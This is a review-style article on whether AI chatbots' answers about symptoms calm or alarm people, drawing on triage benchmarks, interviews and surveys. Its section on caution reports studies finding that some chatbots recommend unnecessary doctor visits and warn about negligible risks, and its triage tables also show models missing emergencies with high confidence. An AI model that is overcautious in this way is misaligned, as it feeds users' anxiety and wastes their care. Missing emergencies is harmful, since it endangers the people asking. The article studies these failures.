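Researchers could resolve the ambiguity by asking readers how likely they think they are to have cancer, how serious it would be and what they should do next, then comparing their answers with a clinician's. A successful explanation would bring readers' answers closer to the clinician's. It would lower anxiety about the harmless scan and leave people appropriately concerned about the suspicious one, so the difference in anxiety between the two scans might grow.

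Doctors might reduce avoidable anxiety by preparing patients before a test. Ross and colleagues suggest that when ordering one, a doctor should tell the patient that she may see the result first, that she can choose not to look, what the best and worst cases are, and how the team would contact her in each. There is little evidence yet that this works. In Steitz's survey, patients who said they had received some counselling beforehand had 0.70 times the odds of becoming more worried compared with other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant (margin of error 0.31 to 1.59). The survey question also didn't distinguish a proper conversation from a passing remark.

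## How the completeness, caution and tone of an answer affect alarm

An answer about a symptom has to cover several possible causes, and the way it presents them can make the same illness seem likely or unlikely. The clearest problem is a list of causes that doesn't say how common each one is. The evidence on caution and tone is weaker because researchers have mostly analysed the wording of answers without asking readers how they felt.

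### A headache with ten possible causes

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a headache and it lists ten possible causes, including tension, dehydration, poor sleep and a brain tumour. If she treats all ten as equally likely, she will put her chance of having a tumour at 10%.

William Hamilton and David Kernick estimated from British general-practice records in 2007 that about 0.09% of patients who see their doctor about a headache have a brain tumour. Her overestimate is therefore:

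**10% ÷ 0.09% ≈ 111 times**

Out of 10,000 such patients, she would expect 1,000 to have a tumour, when only about 9 do.

Few readers would weigh the causes exactly equally, but even a more sensible guess can be far off. If a reader assumes that each of the other nine causes is ten times as likely as the tumour, she gives the tumour a 1 in 91 chance, or 1.1%, which is still 12 times too high.

A longer list of causes can be less alarming if the added causes are harmless. A patient who treats every cause as equally likely would put the chance of a tumour at 33% if the chatbot listed it with two harmless causes, but at 10% if it listed it with nine. Adding serious causes makes her think something dangerous is more likely. If the chatbot replaced three of the nine harmless causes with meningitis, a stroke and a bleed in the brain, she would put the chance of something dangerous at 40%, even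 though her estimate for the tumour would still be 10%.

If a chatbot states how often a symptom has a serious cause, the patient doesn't have to guess. A patient with a headache might guess that she has a 10% chance of a brain tumour. If the chatbot tells her that about 9 in 10,000 people who see a doctor about a headache have one, and she believes it, her estimate falls to 0.09%. But the figure has to suit the person asking. This average would falsely reassure someone who has also just had a first seizure, because their risk is much higher.

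Numbers also don't calm everyone. *Improving health literacy of patients with pulmonary embolism through evidence-based health information* quotes a 29-year-old woman who had had a blood clot in the lung. She said that reading about a risk of 5 or 10% convinced her she would be one of the unlucky ones and "just gave my fear a number". Her risk was far higher than a typical headache patient's, so she had more reason to be afraid. But a person who finds any uncertainty unbearable may react the same way to 9 in 10,000, because it isn't zero.

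A reply can also indicate that something is common without giving a number. In *User Experiences of a Chatbot for Supporting the Self-Management*, a study of chemotherapy patients with long-term catheters and their carers, users felt reassured when the chatbot told them that other patients had the same symptoms.

### How often AI answers give frequencies

AI search tools have often left out how rare medical complications are. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, and Perplexity, an AI search engine. They asked both about the complications of 28 medical procedures, such as breast biopsy. AI Overview gave statistics on how rare the complications were for only 4% of the queries and mentioned the procedure's benefits for only 6%. For Perplexity, the figures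 were 5% and 10%.

The wording of a question also affected which web pages the answer cited. When Wong and colleagues asked why a procedure was safe and then why it was dangerous, on average only 16% of the pages that AI Overview cited in either answer appeared in both. For Perplexity, the figure was 31%. Someone who words a question around a fear may therefore get evidence that supports it.

Even an ordinary word like "common" can mislead. A search for common failures of hernia mesh surgery returned a list of the ways the surgery most often fails, with no indication of how often it fails. A patient could easily conclude that failure itself is common.

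Wong and colleagues argue that such answers could needlessly increase health anxiety, but they didn't test this on readers. They also used early versions of these tools and asked mainly about procedures and disputed diagnoses, so their percentages may not apply to a current chatbot's answer about a headache.

Doctors often try to avoid alarming patients by leaving out unlikely diseases. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, most of the doctors interviewed thought that mentioning an unlikely but serious diagnosis could increase worry. One said they tended not to mention cancer without "a reasonable index of suspicion". A few thought that discussing all the possibilities might reduce anxiety instead. A doctor who leaves out an unlikely disease can at least examine the patient and ask her to come back.

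### Patients frightened by thorough answers

Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, describe the real cases closest to that of the woman with the headache. In July 2026 they interviewed 20 people in Antalya, Turkey, who had been diagnosed with cancer within the past six months and had used a chatbot since. Some found a reply calming. Others described crying, sleeplessness and intense anxiety after seeing the word "cancer" on the screen, reading a list of the worst possibilities or getting an answer that ignored their circumstances.

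One of them, a 42-year-old woman with stage I breast cancer, said that after reading a reply she couldn't go to bed until morning. Her doctor then reassured her, and she no longer asks ChatGPT or Google about illness. The chatbot may have made her outlook seem worse than it was, but Alemdar and colleagues didn't check whether the replies patients described were accurate.

None of the quoted patients says that the thoroughness of an answer made the cancer seem more serious. The frightening lists also came with little personal context and nobody to soften the news, so the interviews can't show which of these caused the alarm. Some of the alarm was warranted. One woman uploaded her biopsy report and learned from the chatbot that she had cancer, with no doctor there to tell her what would happen next.

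Other studies suggest that long answers can be hard to use. da Silva, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *Application of artificial intelligence as postoperative support for patients undergoing thoracic surgery*, showed ChatGPT's answers to 35 patients recovering from chest operations. Those who thought the answers contained too much information had more trouble understanding them, but the researchers didn't measure anxiety. In *Experiences of patients with endometriosis with a digital health application*, patients said that searching the web was frightening, whereas the condensed summary in an app gave them confidence. They also trusted the app because specialists had made it for their condition, so its brevity may not explain their confidence.

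Saying too little can cause anxiety as well. *When Limited Clinical Time With Patients Meets Unlimited Online Information* cites research in which cancer patients dissatisfied with the information they had received were more anxious. Women with breast cancer whose questions had gone unanswered at the start became more anxious over time.

### People who seek frightening information and people who avoid it

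Some patients want full information and are frightened by it. Fanio, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for patient decision-making*, showed a prototype decision aid to five people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The aid compared drug treatment with ablation, a procedure that destroys the heart tissue causing the problem. Most wanted more data, and two said the aid contained too little. Yet they described constant worry about their hearts and fear of the complications they wanted to read about. One said the figures on cardiac outcomes made them anxious, and a picture of a heartbeat on the welcome page upset another.

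Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Experiences of health information-seeking among patients with cancer in China*, found a clearer division among 17 patients in Chongqing. Information generally calmed the interviewees who sought it and frightened those who avoided it. One patient, who had searched the internet through the night, gone to bookshops and taken thick notes, said that a clear understanding was reassuring. Another never looked anything up, because "the more you know, the more troubles".

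The psychologist Suzanne Miller calls these two ways of coping monitoring and blunting. Under threat, monitors look for information about the danger, while blunters distract themselves from it. In an experiment published in 1983, Miller and Charles Mangan gave women awaiting a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, either a lot of information about the procedure or very little. Monitors showed less physical arousal when they were given a lot of information, while blunters showed less when they were given little.

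This distinction fits the patients in Chongqing well, but not those with atrial fibrillation, who sought information like monitors and were alarmed by it like blunters. Wanting information seems to be partly separate from feeling better for having it. Highly health-anxious people are an extreme case, because they search a lot and often feel worse afterwards. Intolerance of uncertainty may explain more of the difference, since monitors who can't accept a small risk will keep looking for information that rules it out instead of reading about it and stopping.

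Neither team measured patients' coping style or tolerance of uncertainty, so that explanation is untested here. Coping styles may also change with experience. For example, the woman in Antalya who stopped asking about illness would now look like a blunter, but she began by asking ChatGPT.

A chatbot can let people choose how much they read. In *Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot*, patients having genetic tests for hereditary breast and ovarian cancer liked being able to skip topics that intimidated them. In *Requirements for mHealth and Augmented Reality Apps for Patient Education*, a study of bowel cancer surgery, patients wanted the same option. A general chatbot could give a short answer and offer the rest on request. That should suit people who avoid threatening information (blunters) and those who seek it out but stay calm (calm monitors),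 but it would do little for someone who always asks for the most frightening part.

### The argument that caution does harm

Developers train chatbots to avoid giving dangerous advice, so replies often recommend seeing a doctor to be on the safe side. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this caution can itself be dangerous for people with anxiety or OCD. A warning about a negligible risk confirms to them that the fear deserved attention, and can lead to more checking, unnecessary tests or skin damage from excessive washing. They suspect that some of the caution exists to protect companies from liability, and they object to anxious users being harmed as a result.

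Guo and colleagues cite Wong and colleagues' findings on AI Overview and Perplexity to support their case. Those findings are better evidence that answers lack context than that they are too cautious, since an answer can list complications without statistics and still not tell anyone to see a doctor.

In a more direct test of their own, the researchers put 21 questions to the web versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Qwen, a Chinese model, in August 2025. Two of them, who have or have had OCD, based the questions on worries they had experienced or could imagine. In one, a dog passes close by on the road, and the user isn't sure whether it touched him and asks about rabies. Gemini told the user to treat any skin exposed to saliva immediately and contact medical authorities. GPT-5 and Qwen said the risk was very low.

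In another question, the user had chest pain that doctors had already judged harmless more than 20 times. Gemini said to see a healthcare provider if worried. GPT-5 advised against going to the emergency room, suggested longer-term care and ways to manage the anxiety, and added a safeguard for new or severe symptoms.

Overall, Guo and colleagues judged that Gemini recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 52% of its replies, GPT-5 in 19% and Qwen in none. One of the researchers who had created the questions assigned these labels, and agreement with a second rater on a sample of ten replies was only moderate. More importantly, none of the questions was meant to describe a real emergency, so a model that told everyone not to worry would have got a perfect score on unnecessary visits.

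One objection to making chatbots less cautious is that missing a real danger usually does more harm than a needless scare. Guo and colleagues reply that a chatbot can be less cautious about the dog without being less cautious about a heart attack, which is true as long as the model can distinguish the two. They acknowledge that developers may make a model overcautious because it can't distinguish them, and in that case reducing false alarms means missing more emergencies.

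In the headache example, a reply that left out tumours would spare 9,991 people in 10,000 a fright but give the other 9 no hint that their headache might need investigating. The chatbot could avoid both giving a bare list and leaving tumours out by saying that most headaches are harmless, giving the frequency of tumours and naming a few signs that would change the advice, such as a first seizure or new weakness on one side of the body.

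Warning signs can also worry an anxious reader by giving them something to check. When a user asked about a brain-eating amoeba after getting water up his nose in the shower, Gemini called the risk "extremely low" but still told him to watch for symptoms. Leaving out that warning would endanger almost nobody. The case for including warning signs is much stronger when the user asks about a headache or a swollen calf.

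### Fearful and compassionate wording

In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) compared the emotions expressed in physicians' and chatbots' answers to 100 questions from a telehealth website. Physicians on the site had already answered the questions, and the researchers put the same ones to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini 2.0 Flash in May 2025. Two of the researchers classified each sentence or phrase as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions, then ranked the categories by how much of each answer they took up.

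Neutral information came first in all of the physicians' answers and in 99 of each chatbot's answers. The two exceptions told the user to get immediate medical attention. The table shows which emotion came second and how long the answers were.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion second | 57 | 80 | 51 |
| Fear second | 10 | 11 | 33 |
| Hope second | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Average length in words | 194 | 477 | 889 |

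Fear was therefore about three times as likely to come second in Gemini's answers as in the physicians', while ChatGPT's answers were similar to the physicians'. The difference between the two chatbots suggests that a frightening tone isn't inherent in the technology. But the study counted plain statements of danger as "fear", such as the statement that COVID-19 can be lethal, so Gemini's answers may have mentioned more dangers without having a more alarmed tone.

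The answers also differed in structure. Physicians often began by asking questions. The chatbots usually began and ended with an emotional statement and listed possible explanations from most to least likely. Ranking the causes is better than listing them at random, but it doesn't show how much more likely one is than another. The woman with the headache would learn that a tumour is the least likely of the ten causes, but not that it affects 9 people in 10,000.

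Burns and colleagues didn't ask anyone how the answers made them feel. Compassionate wording doesn't necessarily make patients calmer. In the kidney-stone trial, patients rated ChatGPT as more empathetic than the urologist, but the urologist's patients were less anxious.

A survey about human doctors suggests that tact and information matter separately. *Diagnostic disclosure, communication quality, and patient experience* asked people with an inherited kidney disease how they had learned of it. Those who said the doctor had been tactless had about twice the odds of having felt anxious, stressed or depressed, and so did those who said they had received poor information. These links held after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But some people were recalling events from years earlier, and the most distressed may have remembered the conversation more harshly. If the pattern is real,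 a kind reply that explains little could still leave patients distressed.

One of the patients in Antalya, a man with stomach cancer, thought his doctor and the chatbot might give the same answer. He said the doctor would prepare him for it first, but "the machine tells me that directly".

### What people decide after asking a chatbot

An answer can be complete, measured and kind and still leave someone with the wrong level of concern. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, tested what people conclude after using a chatbot. The researchers gave 1,298 participants invented medical scenarios, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

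| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. The researchers attribute the gap to how people and models interacted, and they warn that tests with simulated patients don't predict this gap. Evidently, a model's answer can contain the right information without the reader using it to make a decision.

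The models were also poor at choosing a course of action on their own, so some users may have made the wrong choice because they followed bad advice. The overall percentages combine both people who would have stayed at home with an emergency and people who would have gone to hospital with a cold, so they don't show whether false reassurance or needless alarm was more common. The models are now old, but newer ones may have the same difficulty when users leave out important details or misread the reply.

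### Missed emergencies and needless alarm

Tests of triage, or judging how urgently a person needs care, come closer to separating the two kinds of mistake. Recommending less urgent care than the person needs (under-triage) risks false reassurance, while recommending more urgent care than they need (over-triage) risks needless alarm.

The best-known result comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on 60 invented cases, each in 16 versions. The chatbot recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It also recommended care that was too urgent in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home, according to *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026). It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, according to *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies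 in structured evaluation* (epocrates, 2026). But when the case description played down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were nearly 12 times as high. A woman with jaw pain who writes that it's probably just a muscle could therefore get a calmer answer than she should.

The 52% figure is much less reliable than it sounds. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it comes from only four case descriptions, covering severe asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). The original test also made the model choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions.

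Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter, the rate was 21%.

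The free-text answers that counted as under-triage recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two, usually that same day, and none told the patient not to worry. They often told the patient to go to the emergency department if a blood-sugar reading was high or breathing got worse. This advice was less urgent than the official answer, but it would not falsely reassure a frightened patient. The physician who checked a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed with some of the official answers, including the one for asthma.

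This retest doesn't show that ChatGPT Health triages accurately, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't use it in Australia. It does show that the original figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of real emergencies that the product misses. Across all 60 cases, the six models over-triaged somewhat more often than they under-triaged when they answered freely.

Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on a wider range of cases built from real medical conversations and questions. They revealed each patient's information in stages and checked whether the model chose the right action at each stage: asking for more information, or recommending home care, a doctor's visit or urgent care. They ran the test once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. The table shows how often three of the models made each kind of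 mistake.

| Model | Missed a need for urgent care | Urged urgent care wrongly | Recommended a doctor unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.5, with instruction | 9.8% | 16.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with instruction | 13.7% | 8.3% | 48.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemini Pro, with instruction | 37.3% | 6.0% | 14.6% |

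These results show the trade-off that Guo and colleagues hoped to avoid. Gemini Pro rarely sent anyone to a doctor unnecessarily, but it missed almost half of the urgent cases. The instruction made all three models miss fewer urgent cases but recommend more unnecessary visits. The trade-off was only partial, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also became slightly less likely to wrongly recommend urgent care.

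GPT-5.5 also scored all the answers, including its own. A length limit may have cut off some replies before the recommendation, including about 14% of those written without the instruction, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

How often alarm is warranted also depends on how many users are in danger. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people describe their symptoms to GPT-5.5 and 20 need urgent care. At the error rates in the first row, the model would send 17 of the 20 to urgent care and miss 3. It would also send 179 of the other 980. Only about 9% of the people it sent would need urgent care, while more than 99% of those it didn't send would not need it. The three it missed could still come to more harm than the 179 it alarmed unnecessarily.

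Many of the unnecessary recommendations came too early in the conversation. When the patient hadn't said enough, the right action was to ask a question, but the 11 models did so only 19% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who wrote only that she felt dizzy and asked what to do. ChatGPT told her to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen signs that should make her call 911, named stroke and heart problems, and went through some common causes. Only then did it ask whether the room was spinning and whether she had eaten.

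Each part of that reply is reasonable, but a dizzy and frightened person has to read about strokes before reaching the questions that might show she has only missed lunch. In *A Chatbot to Meet Parents' Information Needs for Sickle Cell Trait*, a parent who tried a prototype chatbot that explains newborn screening results liked that it did the opposite, saying "right off the bat" that the result wasn't an emergency. That chatbot already had the baby's result, but when someone describes a new symptom, a chatbot usually has to ask questions before it can honestly say the same.

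Readers can't rely on a chatbot's confidence to judge whether they can safely stay calm. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases and asked them to rate their confidence. The chatbots rated emergencies as less urgent than they were 23 times, each time with high confidence. Nearly all their other answers also had high confidence ratings, so the ratings were almost useless for telling sound answers from dangerous ones.

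## Surveys and interviews with people who ask chatbots about symptoms

People who have asked both chatbots and search engines about their symptoms tend to say the chatbot frightened them less. But survey results differ on whether asking a chatbot leaves people calmer than before, probably partly because researchers worded their questions differently.

### Chinese users who had found web searches frightening

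Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 adults in China between August 2025 and January 2026. They recruited participants through the social media platforms Xiaohongshu and WeChat, and two-thirds were 18 to 25 years old. Participants typically turned to AI when a symptom bothered them but didn't clearly call for a hospital visit, or when it started at night and they were alone.

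Several interviewees who were prone to health anxiety said that web searches had made minor symptoms seem catastrophic, while AI gave them a more proportionate account of the causes and risks. One said, "After asking AI, I felt calmer. It didn't exaggerate the risks." These accounts are more hopeful than older surveys of web searching, in which anxious people usually felt worse afterwards.

Ding and Wang conclude that AI interrupted cycles of reassurance-seeking, but their interviews are weak evidence for that. They interviewed each person only once, had no questionnaire scores for health anxiety, and don't report how many people felt calmer. Someone who used to read about bowel cancer every evening and now asks a chatbot about it instead could truthfully say that she feels calmer, even though she still seeks reassurance every night.

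Some interviewees described cases where alarm was useful. One had expected a problem to go away until AI advised treatment at a major hospital. Another interviewee found hospital visits less daunting after learning which department to go to and which examinations to expect. In Salkovskis's formula, this would count as a better ability to cope.

A few of the accounts include a doctor's opinion, which helps to show whether the calm was warranted, but most do not. One participant with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that people were talking about at the time. The AI's answer gave recent meals as the more likely cause, and the doctor agreed.

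### A score that mixes calm with good judgement

In January 2026, Ding and Wang surveyed 546 adults from an online panel. All had used AI to interpret symptoms and had seen a health professional in the past six months, though not necessarily about the same problem. About two-thirds had a chronic disease that needed regular monitoring or treatment.

The researchers used the interviews to build a scale that they call "calibrated illness appraisal". Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that AI had helped them in five ways:

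- judging more reasonably how serious their symptoms were
- understanding the possible causes more clearly
- feeling less anxious about minor symptoms
- staying composed
- recognising in time when they needed professional care

The average score was 3.79. People who thought more highly of the AI's answers also scored higher on this scale (r = 0.55).

Ding and Wang had no diagnoses or clinicians' judgements to compare with people's worry, so they could not test whether it matched their real risk, as the word "calibrated" suggests it did. The score measures how well people believe they judged their symptoms, and someone who judged them badly may not know it.

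Averaging calm and judgement together can also give a falsely reassured patient a higher score than a rightly alarmed one, as two invented respondents show. Suppose the woman with the aching jaw wrongly decides that she has strained a muscle, when she may be having a heart attack. She might strongly agree with the first four statements and be neutral about the fifth, which gives her (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 5, or 4.6. Now suppose a chatbot frightens the man with the swollen calf into going to hospital, where doctors find a blood clot. He might strongly agree that it improved his judgement but strongly disagree that it made him less anxious or kept him composed, which gives him (5 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 5) ÷ 5, or 3.4.

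The correlation of 0.55 may also reflect general attitudes to chatbots. Respondents rated the AI's quality and their own appraisal in the same sitting, and someone who likes chatbots will probably agree with most favourable statements about them. Ding and Wang acknowledge that people with good experiences of AI may have been more willing to take part.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

Mendel (2025), in *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, compared chatbots with web searching more directly. In February 2024, 281 Americans who had used both tools for health questions rated their feelings about the results. They reported fewer negative feelings and more positive ones about chatbots' answers than about search results, although the typical rating for positive feelings about chatbots was still below the midpoint of the scale.

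The same people found chatbots less useful than search engines. Some of the difference in distress could therefore have come from chatbot answers that were too vague to be frightening.

The order in which people used the tools may matter too. About 62% went to a search engine first with a health question, and 14% to a chatbot. If a search has already shown someone pages about brain tumours, they read the chatbot's answer after the worst of the shock, just as participants in some studies read a simplified test report after the original. Participants also gave a single rating for all their health questions, including routine ones about preventive care or paperwork.

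Greater trust in chatbots doesn't seem to explain the result, because Mendel's participants trusted the two tools about equally. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, also found that trust varied little between sources, although only 63 of their 297 participants had used a chatbot for health information. Ding and Wang's respondents, surveyed about two years after Mendel's, trusted chatbots more than search engines (3.66 against 3.26 out of 5) and nearly as much as physicians (3.82). Chatbots had improved by then, but the survey was also conducted in a different country and included only people who use AI for health.

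In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues (2026) recruited 328 patients in hospital waiting rooms in the United States, Switzerland and Lebanon. Each patient read two answers to a question about medical radiation, one from ChatGPT-3.5 and one from an official website, without being told the source of either. This kept attitudes to AI from affecting the comparison. Patients rated ChatGPT's answers as more reassuring by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. Evidently, a chatbot's answer can reassure patients more than an official one even when they don't know that a chatbot wrote it.

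ChatGPT's answers were sometimes more alarming than the official ones. The official answer about the effects of X-ray-guided procedures gave a 1 in 10,000 risk of skin injury and mentioned a small increase in the chance of cancer. ChatGPT listed radiation sickness, cataracts, infertility and tumours before saying that the benefits usually outweigh the risks. The official answer also said there is no need to wait after an X-ray before trying for a baby, while ChatGPT mentioned gaps of one to three months after significant doses. The half-point advantage is an average over five questions, so patients may not have found these two ChatGPT answers reassuring. Jankowski and colleagues didn't assess accuracy in this study, so the ratings don't show whether the reassurance was warranted.

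### A Polish survey in which anxiety rose

A survey from Poland points the other way. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed 1,044 adults, recruited mainly through Instagram, in March and April 2026. They asked the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit whether its information had made them more anxious about their health.

The average answer was 3.75 out of 5. The median was 4, so at least half of these people gave a 4 or a 5. The question covered only increases in anxiety, so the survey can't show what share felt less anxious. Someone the chatbot had greatly calmed could only choose the lowest score, the same as someone it hadn't affected.

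Women reported a larger increase than men, with averages of 4.06 and 3.41. A randomly chosen woman from the sample would have a higher score than a randomly chosen man about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Among all those who used AI for health, women were also more likely to have asked for extra tests or a second opinion (79% against 50%). Wójcik and colleagues didn't measure how ill or anxious people were beforehand. The women may have had more worrying symptoms, reacted more strongly to similar answers, or been more willing to admit to anxiety.

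The Polish average of 3.75 is almost identical to the Chinese average of 3.79, although the questions were nearly opposite. Chinese respondents tended to agree that AI had calmed them and improved their judgement, while Polish respondents tended to agree that it had made them more anxious. People often agree with whatever a questionnaire says, a habit psychologists call acquiescence, and this may explain the similar averages. The two samples differ in too many other ways to prove it, but the possibility makes either average a poor basis for saying that chatbots calm or alarm people in general.

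### Why people who trust AI report less anxiety

The Polish respondents who trusted AI more reported less of an increase in anxiety. The correlation was -0.54, which is strong for single survey questions. Wójcik and colleagues consider several explanations:

- **Trust calms people.** A man who believes a reply that his twitching calf is harmless can stop worrying, while a man who doubts the reply gets no relief from it.
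- **Fear lowers trust.** A woman whom a chatbot has frightened about a headache may decide that it's unreliable, especially if her doctor then tells her that nothing is wrong.
- **The answers differed.** Someone who asks about a cold will probably get a more comforting reply than someone who describes a lump, and may like the chatbot better for it.

The chatbot answers that people rated probably differed a great deal. In KFF's poll of Americans, 41% of those who use AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. One person in a survey could therefore be rating a general remark about headaches, while another rated an explanation of their own scan.

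Age alone could also produce the correlation of -0.54, which is not adjusted for age. Among the Polish respondents who used AI for health, trust averaged 4.21 out of 5 at ages 25 to 34 but only 1.76 at 65 and over. Older people are more likely to be seriously ill, so they may have had more alarming answers for reasons unrelated to trust.

Mendel's participants trusted chatbots and search engines equally but felt differently about them, and Jankowski and colleagues' patients didn't know which text came from AI. One source can therefore feel more reassuring than another without a difference in trust, though trust may still add to the effect. To find out whether trust comes before calm or after it, researchers would have to ask people how much they trust a chatbot before they ask their question and how anxious they are after reading the reply. They would also need to keep the replies so they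 could compare people who had read similar things.

### Visits that people gave up

Of the 519 Polish respondents who had used AI before a medical visit, 27.7% said they had at some time given up a visit because AI suggested they didn't need one. Among those who gave a definite yes or no, the share was 49% for men and 23% for women. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and other factors, each extra point of trust in AI was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of having given up a visit.

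Men and people with high trust reported less alarm and more cancelled visits. AI may have spared them unnecessary appointments or falsely reassured them. Wójcik and colleagues didn't ask what the symptoms were or how they turned out, so the survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

About 52% of the same group also said they had scheduled a doctor's visit earlier after using AI. On a similar question, only 35.5% said AI had sped up their decision to contact a doctor. People may have had different occasions in mind, but such a large gap is a reason to treat both figures as rough.

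A doctor can correct a misleading chatbot answer more easily if the patient mentions it, but many patients apparently don't. Wójcik and colleagues asked 519 people whether they had told a physician about using AI, and 82.5% said no, most often because they feared a bad reaction. Some of them may never have gone to an appointment. Many of Ding and Wang's interviewees also didn't tell their doctor about using AI, but those who did generally said the doctor responded well and explained more.

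### Anxiety about AI itself

People who say a chatbot made them anxious may be anxious about something other than illness. Durosini, Masiero and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes toward the use of ChatGPT to seek oncological information*, showed 74 healthy Italians an invented conversation in which a person just diagnosed with cancer asks ChatGPT to explain a medical report. The participants then wrote down their thoughts, concerns and emotions.

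Twenty-five answers mentioned anxiety, fear or worry, and only one mentioned feeling calm. But the researchers link 10 of the 25 to anxiety about the progress of AI and nine to fear of getting wrong information. The other six expressed worry, for example about the future and how people will use AI. Another 21 answers expressed trust, mostly because ChatGPT seemed useful.

These participants weren't ill, and only six had ever used a chatbot for health purposes, so their answers are poor evidence of how patients feel. They do suggest, however, that the Polish correlation between low trust and higher anxiety may reflect doubt about whether to believe the chatbot. The Polish question was specifically about health anxiety, but a person who doesn't know whether to believe a reply about a lump may well become more anxious about the lump.

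### What national surveys ask

Large representative surveys have mostly measured whether people find chatbots useful. In the Pew survey that Yam reports, 25% of US adults said they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among all who use chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not very or not at all helpful. The report has no figures on whether people were more or less worried afterwards.

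In Germany, a representative survey of 1,145 people for the digital industry association Bitkom (2025) found that 45% had asked a chatbot about symptoms or general health questions. Half of these users said they understand their symptoms better with a chatbot than with an ordinary web search. However, the experiments with test reports showed that people who feel they understand medical information don't always feel calm.

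In a December 2025 poll of 913 people for the German health insurer KKH, 79% called online information about illness helpful and 15% said it unsettled them. The question covered everything online, from hospital websites to forums, so the results aren't specific to chatbots. Respondents also had to choose between "helpful" and "unsettling", although a page can be both.

The most direct question comes from a US poll of about 1,000 people by the marketing company Exploding Topics, described in *AI Listens Better Than Your Doctor (But Could Make You Feel Worse)* (Martin, 2026). About 70% of those who use AI for health said they generally feel at least somewhat reassured when they ask about symptoms, and fewer than 10% said they end up more concerned. The question is fairer than the Polish one because people could report a change in either direction. But the company ran the poll for its own website,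 and it deserves less weight than Pew's, which draws on a panel of randomly selected adults.

In the same poll, 25% of users said following AI health advice had led to a "serious problem", and another 20% reported a minor one. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as serious. Many users could still have felt reassured, since people feel relief when they read an answer and may discover only later that it was wrong.

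The four surveys of users' feelings asked such different things that we can't combine their results:

| Survey | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and Wang, China | Whether AI had calmed them and improved their judgement, as one score | 3.79 out of 5 |
| Wójcik and colleagues, Poland | Whether AI had increased their health anxiety | 3.75 out of 5 |
| Mendel, US | Negative feelings about results from chatbots and search engines | Fewer with chatbots |
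| Martin, US | Whether they generally feel reassured or more concerned | About 70% reassured, under 10% more concerned |

### Memory and missing users

All four surveys rely on people's memory of how they felt. A man who panicked over a chatbot's answer may remember it as a sensible first step after his doctor tells him he is fine. Someone who asked about both a rash and a lump may have to combine a calming answer and a frightening one into a single rating. None of the surveys recorded how long any relief lasted or whether people soon asked the same question again.

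Surveys of current users also miss people who gave up on chatbots because the answers frightened them, like the woman in Antalya who no longer asks ChatGPT about illness. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot calms 60 of the 100 people who try it and alarms the other 40. If 54 of the calmed people keep using it but only 20 of the alarmed people do, a later survey of all current users will show that it calmed 73% of them (54 of 74), compared with 60% of everyone who tried it.

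Recruitment can distort the results in the opposite direction if anxious people are more likely to ask chatbots. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of 2023 and 2024 data from nearly 100,000 young adults in the United States. About 52% of those who used AI for health questions screened positive for anxiety, compared with about 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, ethnicity, sex and socioeconomic status. As with web searching, the link doesn't show whether the anxiety or the questions came first. The screening also covered anxiety in general, not only worry about illness.

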